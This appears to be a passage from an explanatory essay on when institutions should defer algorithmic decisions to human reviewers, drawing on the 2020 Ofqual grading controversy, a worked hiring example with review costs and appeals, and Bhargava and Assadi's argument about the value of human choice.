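Suppose two students both deserve an A, and their teachers propose one for each. The first is in a group of five, where the system relies on the teacher's grade. The second is in a group of 30, at a school where 10% of students usually get an A. Her teacher proposes six As and ranks her fourth. If the model limits the group to three As, she gets a B. The school's past results may predict the number of As very well, but they don't show whether she is better than earlier students.

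Because teachers were usually optimistic, the small-group rule tended to benefit students in small groups. Ofqual acknowledged that the rule produced much higher results in some AS and A-level subjects, where small groups are more common than at GCSE, the exams students take at about 16. Ofqual's analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias between demographic or socio-economic groups, but a student could still lose a grade because she was in a large class.

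Ofqual also tested the model on 2019 results, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, its predictions were within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students. An error of one grade can still decide whether a student gets a university place. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reported that the process lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade.

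Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) concedes that the approach "did not command public confidence". Ofqual decided that students would receive their teachers' grades unless the standardised grade was higher, and its chair at the time apologised.

This reversal doesn't prove that the teachers' grades were more accurate, because the students never sat the exams. Standardisation also had a real goal, to stop students with generous teachers from gaining an advantage over equally good students with strict ones. The model addressed that goal but gave little weight to another, that a student's grade should depend on her own work. The Office for Statistics Regulation expresses concern in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* that public bodies have become less willing to use models for fear of a similar backlash.

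### Reviewing some cases at random

The firm can look for unrecorded goals by having the recruiter read a few randomly chosen files from outside the deferral band. This helps only if she writes down what she finds. If the firm records only her verdicts and the interview results, a random sample at a score of 0.2 will show the same £9 loss as before.

Suppose she reads 20 files, at a cost of £100, and notes which applicants would train staff well. If she finds none, the firm can reasonably stop, because that result would have less than a 3% chance of occurring if one applicant in six were a good trainer. If she finds ten, the share is almost certainly high enough to justify more reviews. If she finds three or four, the firm would need to read more than 500 files to distinguish a share of one in five from one in six. The extra reading isn't worthwhile, because the average gain or loss from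 a review would be small either way.

Random review can also uncover goals that nobody had thought of, if the firm asks the reviewer an open question. The recruiter might write that several rejected applicants speak a language common among the crew, and the managers can then decide whether that matters.

### Using a range of weights

The managers may agree that training matters but not that it's worth exactly £50. At a score of 0.2, deferring is worthwhile if training is worth more than £45. If the managers' estimates range from £60 to £100, they can defer these applicants without agreeing on a figure, and if the estimates range from £10 to £40, they can reject them. They need to discuss the value further only if their estimates fall on both sides of £45.

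Using a range of weights is better than hiding the disagreement in a single number. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that institutions usually add several goals into one target, which quickly becomes unwieldy and rarely gets much debate. But a range of weights doesn't help with a goal that the managers have forgotten.

### Sending some categories to people

A firm can also send certain kinds of cases to a person regardless of their scores. This works well if the form contains a clue to the unrecorded quality. Suppose 25 of the 100 applicants who score 0.2 mention having taught or coached someone, and 12 of those 25 are good trainers, compared with eight of the other 75.

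| Files the recruiter reads | Good trainers found | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | £100 |
| The 25 that mention teaching or coaching | 12 | £235 |
| The other 75 | 8 | −£135 |

Reading only the 25 files more than doubles the gain. But the firm misses eight good trainers, who may not have thought to mention coaching. Applicants who learn about the rule can also add a line about coaching to their forms, which makes the clue less useful.

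The English small-group rule was a category of this kind. It selected the cases where the model was weakest rather than those where a student was most likely to have been misjudged. An institution should therefore choose its categories by what a reviewer is likely to find, and check who benefits from them.

### Letting people appeal

Appeals use information the institution doesn't have, because applicants know things about themselves that the form didn't cover. Suppose 40% of the good trainers at 0.2 appeal, and 5% of the others. The recruiter reads 12 files and finds eight good trainers, for a net gain of £180, more than she gained by reading all 100. If 40% of both groups appeal, she reads 40 files to find the same eight people, and the gain falls to £40.

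The firm can encourage good trainers to appeal by telling applicants that it values training ability. It also has to let the recruiter act on what she learns. If she is allowed to check only whether the program applied the rule correctly, the good trainers will lose their appeals, as would the amputee who had no foot problems.

Even a successful appeal may come too late. Ofqual's *Autumn Series 2020 Consultation Decisions* (2020) describes a plan to let students who were unhappy with their grades take an exam once schools had reopened. The exam let them show what they could do, but it was little use to someone who needed the grade for a course starting that September.

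Since only rejected applicants appeal, the firm still needs random reviews to catch the bullies at 0.95.

### When "unrecorded goals" are an excuse

A reviewer can defend almost any decision by claiming to have seen something that the data missed. The managers who overrode the job test could have made this claim, and the study of them couldn't completely rule it out. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi, 2024) cites a 2012 study by Lauren Rivera in which elite professional firms often favored candidates who shared their interviewers' leisure pursuits and experiences. An interviewer could call this similarity "fit" and treat it as an unrecorded goal.

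Results alone often can't show whether human judgment was useful. Bhargava and Assadi also describe a 1987 study of students whom a medical school first rejected and later admitted. The admissions committee's preferences, formed through interviews, accounted for 72% of the difference between these students and those it accepted at first. The two groups later did about equally well in their clinical work and were about equally likely to drop out. This could happen if the interviewers had learned nothing useful, or if they had chosen students for some quality that neither measure captures.

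Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. The decision maker may apply a rule inconsistently, or may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks runners by the color of their sneakers. The firm should check for both.

To test consistency, the firm can have two recruiters separately read the same 100 closed files and mark the 20 best trainers. They would agree on about four if they chose at random, so agreement on 15 would show that they are responding to the same things in the files. They might still share a prejudice, so the firm can give other recruiters copies without names, schools or hobbies. If their choices differ substantially from the first pair's, those details were affecting the recruiters' judgement of who can train people.

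The more important test is whether supervisors later show the quality the recruiter predicted. The firm can ask new staff after six months how well their supervisors trained them, without revealing her predictions. It needs to compare supervisors she marked as good trainers with those she didn't, so she should also make predictions about some of the people the program advances. If the new staff notice no difference, the firm has no reason to keep paying for her judgement on this point.

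These tests work only if the recruiter names the quality before anyone knows the result. If she advances someone for his training ability and he turns out to be a poor trainer, she can't then claim she chose him for his loyalty. The same requirement should apply to managers and public officials. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research on housing authorities that prioritized veterans over households with especially high rents. The officials may have intended this, but they rarely explained why, so it is hard to tell whether the rule served an additional goal or was a mistake.

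Until a claimed goal passes such tests, the firm should allow few exceptions. Bhargava and Assadi cite a long line of research in which people who overrode a formula when a case seemed special made worse decisions overall than if they had always followed it.

### Whether choosing has a value of its own

There may be a reason to let people choose whom they work with even if they predict job performance badly. Bhargava and Assadi accept that interviews, by which they mean any hiring process in which people decide, are poor predictors and that algorithms often do better. They argue that employers would still lose something by handing the decision to an algorithm.

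Their argument comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who identified three kinds of value in making a choice. Instrumental value is the better chance of getting the result you want. Representative value comes from what a choice expresses about the person who makes it. A present for your partner means more if you choose it yourself, even if your partner would have chosen better. Symbolic value comes from the standing that being allowed to choose reflects. An adult whose doctor dictated her bedtime might sleep better but would feel treated like a child.

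Better algorithms can remove only the instrumental reason for letting people choose their colleagues, which is that their choices lead to better results. Letting a team pick its new supervisor would still allow the team to express its own judgement and show that the firm trusts it.

One objection is that most employees never take part in hiring, so they can hardly feel demeaned when a program does it. Bhargava and Assadi reply that symbolic value depends on what people in a particular workplace normally expect to decide. They claim that choosing has some value, but accept that accuracy can matter more, for example when an airline chooses pilots.

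A harder objection is that if a team chooses less accurately than a program would, good applicants lose jobs so that the team can express itself. If the team is expressing a preference for people with the same hobbies, that is a reason to limit its choice.

The argument is also little help in deciding which cases to defer. If the firm considers a human decision worth £2 in itself, the net cost of a review falls from £5 to £3, and the deferral band widens from 0.283–0.575 to 0.25–0.625. But the firm's recruiter won't work with the supervisors she selects, so it's not clear that her decisions about application forms have this value.

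Bhargava and Assadi suggest that an employer could have an algorithm screen applicants and leave the final decision to a member of the organization. The logistics firm could do this by letting each depot's staff choose among the finalists. The staff would get most of the value of choosing their colleague, and the firm could set the deferral band for the earlier stage by weighing what the recruiter's reviews add against what they cost.
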